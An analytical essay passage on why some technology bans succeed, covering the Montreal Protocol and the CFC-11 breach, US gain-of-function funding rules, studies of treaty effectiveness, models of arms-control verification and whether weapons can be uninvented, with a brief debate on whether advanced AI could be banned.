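The Protocol took effect in January 1989. It needed ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, so no small country could hold it up alone. By contrast, any one of 44 countries can hold up the 1996 nuclear test ban by not ratifying it.

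Partial cuts would not have saved the ozone layer, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten the schedule as they learned more. Expert panels report at least every four years, so negotiators regularly have new evidence. If the parties cannot agree by consensus, they can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries. The change then binds every party without new ratification, although adding a chemical does require ratification. The parties set the main CFC deadlines by consensus, agreeing in 1990 to end production in rich countries by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date to 1996.

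Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade restrictions. Parties could not buy CFCs from them after 1990. Later, parties also could not sell them CFCs or import their refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that hoped to profit by staying out would have lost most of its customers.

Poor countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a Multilateral Fund. The fund started with $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which they soon did. According to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, it works through UN agencies and the World Bank to pay for things like converting factories. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Almost half was unspent money from earlier years.

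A committee of ten parties to the Montreal Protocol handles non-compliance. Any party can report another or itself. The committee usually starts by proposing a plan and offering help, though the parties can suspend a country's trading rights under the treaty. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its CFC exports, foreign donors paid to close its plants, and production ended in 2000. Smuggling was also a problem in those years, especially into the United States, where a new tax had made legal CFCs expensive.

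Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat says the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, though this figure leaves out chemicals that factories use as raw materials, which the treaty exempts.

### The CFC-11 breach

The worst known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty banned it everywhere from 2010.

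CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere for about 52 years on average, so about 1/52 of it disappears each year. At a concentration of 230 parts per trillion, it would fall by about 4.4 parts per trillion a year if all emissions stopped. Old foam and appliances were still leaking CFC-11, so the concentration fell by only about 2 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012. After 2012, the decline slowed to about 1 part per trillion a year.

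In 2018 American scientists estimated that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%. They said changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. But the gap between northern and southern concentrations had widened at the same time, which suggested a new source in the northern hemisphere.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced the rise in emissions to eastern China using frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Pollution reaches these stations in plumes, which appear as spikes above the clean background. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the spikes grew after 2012, while stations in Europe, North America and Australia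 recorded signals consistent with falling emissions.

The researchers then used weather data to simulate where the air behind each reading had been. From this they calculated how much a tonne of CFC-11 from any area would have raised that reading, and looked for the pattern of emissions that best fitted all the readings. They found that eastern China had emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, as members of the team explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could trace the rest, because much of the world is too far from a monitoring station.

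The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. Chinese authorities found and closed some of the illegal production plants, according to The Conversation (2019). The treaty's other parties asked for more data and research but imposed no penalty on China.

The emissions soon fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used the same two stations and estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, no more than before the breach. Global emissions fell to 45,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2020, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), one of the treaty's regular expert reviews. Eastern China's decline explains 60 ± 30% of the global decline, which is too wide a range to show whether there was a second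 large source.

Air measurements also gave evidence that someone had been making new CFC-11, and that old foam was not simply leaking faster. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and eastern China's emissions of that chemical reached 11,300 ± 1,900 tonnes in 2016, then fell to 6,300 ± 1,100 tonnes in 2019. NOAA estimates that the illegal production will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years and of global average ozone by about one year.

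### Why it was easier to catch than a secret weapon

Most CFC-11 eventually escapes into the air. It has no natural source and lasts long enough to spread around the world, so scientists in Hawaii and South Korea could detect the breach without China's permission. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could keep the capacity to make thousands of tons of anthrax idle without releasing any, and it took an accident at Sverdlovsk to give outsiders a clue. Nuclear tests, like CFC-11, can be detected from abroad, but they show up within minutes, while the CFC-11 breach went on for about five years before anyone reported it. Air sampling also misses CFC-11 still sealed in new foam, which may leak for decades.

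Compliance was easier mainly because the violators were businesses, which were breaking Chinese law to save money on foam. The Chinese government had accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories and had no strategic use for the chemical, so it lost little by cracking down. In the Soviet germ programme, by contrast, the government responsible for enforcing the ban was itself violating it.

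The monitoring still has large gaps. In 2022, NOAA could not tell whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had stopped, and scientists could explain only part of an increase in five rarer CFCs. The discrepancy is greater for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. It does little harm to ozone, but the parties brought it under the treaty in 2016. Measurements of the air implied emissions of 17,200 tonnes in 2019, almost eight times the 2,200 tonnes that researchers calculated from official reports and regulations.

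At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade.

### The ozone layer today

The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year. Recovery is clearest in the upper stratosphere and over Antarctica in September. Models predict a small recovery in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, but measurements have not shown one.

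The weather affects the ozone hole so much that the trend is hard to judge from single years. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and says the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

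The exemption for chemicals used as raw materials may now matter more than the illegal CFC-11 did. Governments had assumed that about 0.5% of these chemicals would escape during manufacturing. Reimann (2026) puts the figure at about 3.6%, and production is growing. Even if every company obeys the treaty, continued leaks at that rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven).

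## Research that makes viruses more dangerous: advisers, funders and a partial ban

The American government has spent fifteen years trying to restrict gain-of-function experiments that it often funded itself, whereas the ozone treaty restricted companies that sold a product.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is harmless. The disputed experiments could make viruses or bacteria better at infecting people, spreading among them or killing them. Supporters argue that dangerous changes arise in nature anyway. H5N1 bird flu passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997. They say that if scientists know which changes would let such a virus spread from person to person, they can watch for those changes in the wild and start developing vaccines early.

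It is unclear how often this has worked. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson challenges defenders to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous experiments helped produce. His challenge is weaker against the claim about early warning, because a warning is hard to trace to a single experiment.

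### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 that could pass between mammals through the air. The natural virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for both projects.

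The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the results. Most of the board's 23 voting members were microbiologists, doctors or other life scientists, though it also had security specialists and a former judge. The board could only give advice, and the NIH ran its meetings. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

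The NIH accepted the advice and passed it on to the journals. Later that month NIH director Francis Collins, infectious disease institute head Anthony Fauci and a colleague defended the research in the Washington Post, but supported limiting the sensitive details to people with a legitimate need for them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting of 22 people, mostly flu specialists and including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group favoured full publication.

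On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It had respectable reasons. The revised papers made clear that the viruses were less deadly than early reports had suggested, and officials had found no practical legal way to give the details only to approved readers. The government had also issued new rules for overseeing such research the day before. But Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had designed the agenda to produce the result. His charge is hard to test because part of the briefing was secret. The December vote shows that a board made up mostly of scientists could refuse their colleagues. By March the evidence had changed, but so had the people presenting it, some of whom had a stake in the answer.

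In July 2014, as laboratory accidents were reviving the argument, the NIH dismissed eleven of the board's longest-serving members and described this as overdue turnover.

### Two pauses

Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped the most disputed experiments themselves. In January 2012, 39 of them announced a 60-day halt, which they extended to a year and then chose to end. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the government issued new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens in February 2013, a month after the halt ended. The halt worked because a few dozen people, who mostly knew one another, ran nearly all the relevant laboratories.

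The government's own pause followed accidents in 2014, when a federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped funding for experiments that it expected to make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH exempted 10 of them over the next three years.

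Other projects never came under the pause because officials decided they did not fit its definition. In 2016 an NIH committee considered a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit funding coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Emails obtained by a campaign group and described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* indicate that the committee relied largely on EcoHealth's own assurances. The NIH did require EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The government suspended the group's funding in 2024, long after the experiments, and in 2025 barred it from funding for five years.

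The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic. The pandemic's origin is still disputed. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes a natural origin as the mainstream scientific view, while several American agencies, including the CIA, lean towards a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence.

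### Three projects in five years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a committee to review proposals before the NIH could fund them. The committee considered only proposals involving pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and the rules exempted surveillance and vaccine work. The scientists Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak.

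The committee could review only what the funders sent it, and by early 2023 they had sent it three projects. There may have been very little research of this kind, or the definition may have been so narrow, and the funders may have read it so leniently, that most of the worrying work never reached the committee. Outsiders could not tell, because the government published neither the committee's membership nor the projects the funders had decided not to refer. In 2023 GAO asked the department to publish more about who took part in the reviews and what expertise they had, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

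COVID-19 exposed another problem with the definition. The virus killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, so an experiment on a similar virus might not have counted as work on a highly virulent pathogen. In January 2023 the biosecurity board proposed covering a broader set of viruses (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2023). The White House adopted a new policy in May 2024. It covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than an earlier draft that had alarmed many scientists (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

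### The order of 2025 and the ban of 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime. The deadline passed in early September, and Britschgi (2025) reported that advocates of tighter biosafety feared the administration was backing away from its promise.

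By then the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. According to Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, at least 22 of them involved tuberculosis, and an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so specialists do not usually consider it a pandemic threat. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly.

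The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. No government had yet passed a law against mirror organisms, and some scientists think a ban is premature.

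A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of the same outcomes. Agencies may fund it after an independent body has confirmed that it does not belong in the first category. The policy explains "potential" as an outcome that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", but it gives no figure for that or for a "substantial risk". A project with a 5% chance of producing a more transmissible virus could therefore be eligible for funding or barred from it, depending on whether reviewers call that chance non-trivial or substantial. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, but it doesn't explain how a benefit could make research eligible for funding if the policy prohibits it outright.

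Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" in practice, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad definitions would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria, which would make it easier for reviewers to reach the same answer.

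Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until November, to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until both were in place.

### Who can judge the work?

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, wrote that funders would no longer grade their own homework under the new policy, Reardon reports. This is partly true. The government must name the members of the review body, who must have no conflicts of interest, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless each year. But researchers still make the first declaration themselves, and the body only makes a recommendation to the funder.

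The NIH oversees laboratory safety largely by default. Congress has never told any agency to regulate biological research, except for work on a list of especially deadly pathogens, so the NIH does it by attaching conditions to its grants. In a draft law article, *The Republic of Science Grants*, Bloomfield judges the agency good at choosing projects and writing rules, but weak at enforcing the rules or noticing when researchers have too much freedom. He warns that funders are vulnerable to regulatory capture, and would have an agency more used to enforcement oversee the most dangerous work. The molecular biologist Alina Chan also wants an independent regulator, according to The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*.

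Defenders of the old arrangement reply that outsiders cannot judge the science. The tuberculosis suspensions are good evidence for this view, because they are roughly what one would expect when officials who don't know the field well apply a broad phrase. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who works on biosecurity, adds that even researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

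But the experts do not agree either. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from a single laboratory working on such flu viruses. They took a 0.2% chance per year that a worker would become infected and a 5% to 60% chance that the infection would then spread widely, which together give a risk of between 0.01% and about 0.1% a year. Fouchier answered that, with its precautions, his laboratory should cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Fouchier knew his own laboratory far better than his critics did, but his figure assumes that every safeguard works almost perfectly and leaves little room for unforeseen mistakes. An outsider with experience of accidents in other industries might judge that assumption better than a virologist.

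This makes it useful to distinguish people who understand the work from people who depend on it. Lipsitch and Osterholm understood it well enough to object. President Eisenhower's science committee played a similar part in the test ban debate by checking the weapons laboratories' claims without depending on their budgets.

### What a funding rule can reach

A funding condition is an easy way to impose a ban, because the NIH can suspend a project by letter, without a prosecution. The penalties are severe for a large university. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funds and, for up to five years, its eligibility for new life science grants. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that false statements could also bring liability under the False Claims Act,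 the main American law against defrauding the government.

Federal funding rules have much less force over research that somebody else pays for. In 2022 Boston University scientists reported that they had made a hybrid coronavirus, and the NIH asked why they had not consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2026 policy would require a university with federal grants to report such work every year, but would not forbid it. For laboratories without federal money, the policy only strongly recommends similar procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all American research of this kind would take a new statute. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2025, some to ban federal grants for this research and others to create an independent review board. Florida had already gone further in 2023, when it banned all research in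 the state that is likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever pays for it.

Verification is also weak. The Boston experiment became known because the scientists published it. Academics nearly always want to publish, but a company may not, and a state weapons programme certainly would not. Think Global Health's *Biosecurity Blind Spots and Kenya's Carbon Market* (2026) cites a Chinese-funded private laboratory that a local code inspector discovered in California in 2022. No federal grant office would have had any reason to look for it.

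The 2026 policy forbids US government grants for work in "countries of concern", which also removes most American influence over how that work is done. In 2013 a laboratory in Harbin, China, published its own experiments on hybrid bird flu viruses. Chan counts at least 53 laboratories of the highest security level in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999. Foreign governments can also impose controls. In 2012 the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to an American journal.

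A ban made by policy is also easy to undo. The 2026 policy replaced one that was only two years old, and the next president could replace it just as quickly. Still, Wolinetz (2024) told senators that oversight has to be flexible because the science changes quickly, which is a sensible argument for leaving details out of a statute.

### A test case for banning AI?

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued online with people who were optimistic that governments could stop dangerous AI. He told them to "solve a ban on gain-of-function research first", which he considered the easier problem. He thought the attempt would either teach them something useful or end their false hopes sooner.

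Some replies disputed that it was easier. They argued that the NIH was an old bureaucracy with settled views and little tolerance for outsiders, whereas no agency yet owned AI policy and officials were still asking what to do. If advanced AI cost more than a billion dollars to build, a regulator might have to watch fewer than twenty companies, rather than every laboratory with the right equipment. Another reply urged patience, because smoking bans came roughly fifty years after scientists established that cigarettes cause cancer.

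The record of the 2014 pause supported Yudkowsky's side. The pause applied only to federal money and lasted three years, and during it the NIH allowed Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher, to continue some of his work. AI developers could likewise claim that their project was not the forbidden kind. One participant recalled that when the federal government restricted money for stem cell research, California paid for it instead. Others expected the researchers to care far more about the outcome than the public did, which is Olson's argument about small groups.

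Since then the United States has adopted a funding ban much broader than the 2014 pause, which partly answers Yudkowsky's challenge. The ban came fifteen years after the bird flu experiments, and only after a pandemic that killed millions. Most of the promoters never changed their minds; they lost after an election replaced the people who ran the NIH. Private research remains legal in most of the country. Grant conditions would also be a poor model for AI, because the leading AI companies rely mainly on investors and customers, not government grants.

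## What studies of many bans have found

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, and historians mostly write about the few that succeeded or failed dramatically. To find out how treaties perform in general, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of their effects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman explained on the website Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effect. Only about 82 of those reported results in enough detail to combine, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier.

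Studies of child labour and of trade flows use different units, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic. This is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no significant effect on average. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring the terms.

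Outside trade and finance, the team compared treaties with and without four features: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was linked to better results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the review's protocol, describes plans to compare treaties by subject and by enforcement, so the team probably did not pick out this pattern after seeing the results. The finding also fits the Montreal Protocol, which threatened countries that did not join with trade restrictions, and the case of Syria's chemical weapons, where inspectors found the gaps but nobody could make the government fill them.

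But governments choose which clauses to accept. If they accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to obey, enforcement will look more effective than it is. Oversight will look useless even where it helps if governments insist on it mainly when they distrust each other.

### What the review can say about weapons

A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not how large it is. Quadrupling the data roughly doubles the Z-statistic for the same effect. Trade economists have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, but only eight states have ever declared stocks of chemical weapons, so even a treaty that eliminated all of those stocks would provide only eight cases to study.

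Secret breaches also make bans look more effective than they are. A study that scored compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 would probably have counted the Soviet Union as a success, although it was secretly violating the treaty. Membership figures exaggerate the effect of bans too, because states that have already given up a weapon are the most willing to sign.

Other errors make bans look less effective than they are. Studies that compare a treaty's members with non-members miss its influence on the non-members. For example, Roosevelt's 1943 promise on gas borrowed its wording from a treaty the United States had not ratified. If a ban discourages a government from ever starting a programme, there is usually no record to count.

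Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied some of these treaties too little to detect a benefit, but still conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The evidence on weapons bans doesn't support a conclusion that strong, since "no significant effect" may only mean that nobody has found a good way to measure the effect.

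The review also found larger effects when researchers evaluated a treaty at its signing than at ratification or later. Poirier suggests that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between governments, may matter more than the law that follows. Another possibility is that governments sign after they have changed course. The United States, for example, gave up germ weapons more than two years before it signed the treaty against them.

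### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

States must detect a breach before they can punish it, but they seldom allow each other unrestricted inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections strong enough to reveal cheating may also show an enemy where to attack. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. In each period, a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability τ. Success would be worth G to the cheat, and S is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance, which the cheat loses if caught. The model assumes that a new weapon becomes known as soon as it exists. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, an agreement deters cheating if

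[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from trying. If S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, the watcher must catch at least a third of failed attempts when the programme has a 10% chance of success per period, and almost 88% when the chance is 20%. A country with experienced weapons scientists therefore needs much closer watching than a beginner.

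If satellites and spies can achieve that detection rate, the two states can agree without inspectors. Otherwise the watched state has to open up, which may make attacking it more attractive. If reassuring the other state takes more openness than the watched state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman also show that without this trade-off the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see a breach at once and be no worse off than if there had been no agreement, and until then both sides would have saved the cost of arming.

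Iraq is their most striking example. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal a laboratory. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Most American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

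Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. France wanted inspections, but British ministers feared they would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard" and show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

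### How far the trade-off explains the record

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that vary in period, weapon and type of state. The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly affected some very important negotiations. The cases do not show how often it decides the outcome, because they include only proposals that governments took seriously enough to argue about. They leave out ideas that never got that far, such as a ban on large fusion tests. That ban would probably have needed no inspectors, yet neither Washington nor Moscow proposed it to the other before the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb in 1952. Coe and Vaynman could reply that detection would have come too late, but officials never got as far as weighing that problem.

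The severity of a trade-off is also hard to judge without knowing how the talks ended. Coe and Vaynman say that during the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, both superpowers came to see the risks of missile inspections as mild. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals' warnings were mainly meant to protect the generals from embarrassment. But Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted agreements, which may be why he discounted the warnings.

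*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) makes a similar point, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Instruments determine how large a test could go undetected, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opponents have this power only because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. That seems too strong. The American laboratories opposed a test ban in 1978 because they wanted to keep testing, and better inspections of Soviet territory would not have changed that.

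The model also assumes that the watcher can punish a cheat it catches. But Western governments had a defector's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989 and could do very little with the information.

### Two questions about a technology

In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They first consider how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, but a fermenter, to use Daley's example, can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

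Their second question is how widely the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces, because inspections reveal more when the technology is widely used. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks, but inspectors at a drone factory may see parts and methods used in many other weapons and products.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits agreed | Warships and aircraft: limits agreed, with restricted inspections or none |
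| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits agreed |

Satellites are a useful test because they came into wider use and their purposes became harder to identify. The superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when satellites did only a few jobs and American intelligence could usually tell what each one was for. By the late 1970s, ordinary military units and many businesses used satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

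Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one, 24 in all. This guards against cherry-picking much better than using a few famous cases. But the list leaves out anything that never became a weapon, so it misses technologies that governments dropped early. Vaynman and Volpe also already knew how each negotiation had ended when they classified the technologies. Only five cases fall into the worst group, and one of them, modern biotechnology, is banned as a weapon under the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this case as support for their theory because the convention has no verification. A sceptic could reply that states signed an agreement where the theory predicted none.

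### Restraint without a treaty

Some technologies stall even though no treaty forbids them. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which people had strong reasons to pursue a technology but held back. Its 2023 summary, by Rick Korzekwa, covers three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Regulation and public opposition limited nuclear power, scientists' doubts did much to discourage geoengineering, and medical ethics kept challenge trials rare. Korzekwa estimated the value at stake at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. He was unsure how much of it any one developer could have captured, and a company has little reason to fight for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

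The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples of restraint from the history of technology in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and argues that such restraint is more common than people assume. He is probably right, because abandoned projects leave fewer records than finished ones and attract fewer historians.

Both surveys started from cases in which somebody held back, so they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Fifty such cases would be most of sixty tempting technologies but only 1% of five thousand, and nobody has a full list of tempting technologies. Researchers also have to distinguish restraint from lack of interest. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons, for example, was much easier because few people in Washington thought they were useful. And a country that seems to have dropped a technology may be working on it in secret, as the Soviet Union was with germ weapons.

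### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, partly dispute the common objection to disarmament that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. If designers stop working and train no successors, that knowledge is lost when they die, and a later generation will have to go through something like the original invention again.

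Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how slowly the first copies of the atomic bomb appeared. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Excellent physicists with Stalin's full support still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that American weapons designers insisted their computer programs could not replace human judgement, and that only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left.

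The delays have another explanation. Even with perfect instructions, the Soviet Union would still have had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the four years was spent relearning skills.

An American experiment also counts against them. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, and they succeeded (Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* tells the story). They never had to build it, though, and much of the tacit knowledge would be needed for that step. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

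So a long halt would probably make advanced warheads harder to rebuild, and simple ones much less so. In 1978 the weapons laboratories made a similar argument against a test ban, warning that designers would lose their skills. Supporters of disarmament see that loss as an advantage, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats it as one part of making disarmament last. But nobody has observed such a loss directly, because no nuclear power has stopped for a generation and then tried to build warheads again. The evidence comes from countries that were learning to make a bomb.

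### Will people eventually build everything they can?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, if one country or generation declines to develop something, another will develop it.

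The history of the hydrogen bomb fits this well. Soviet work began before Truman's decision, and Britain, China and France later built hydrogen bombs of their own. Cases where several people independently invented the same thing fit it too. But these examples include only technologies that somebody built, which is the reverse of the selection problem in the restraint surveys.

The surveys cannot refute the conjecture either. It gives no date, so its defenders can say that any unbuilt technology may still be built later. Bostrom allowed that it could be false, for example if people never developed some possible technology even though research in general continued. A permanent and effective worldwide ban would be such a case, but no ban on a technology has lasted long enough to show that it is permanent. The Geneva Protocol dates only from 1925, and it did not ban the production of poison gas.

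The conjecture is equally consistent with a ban that delays a weapon by five years and one that delays it by five hundred, but the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to support a ban. Herbert York thought American restraint on the hydrogen bomb was worth a small risk, even though he expected the weapon to be built anyway, probably a few years later.

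## How AI companies gained political influence

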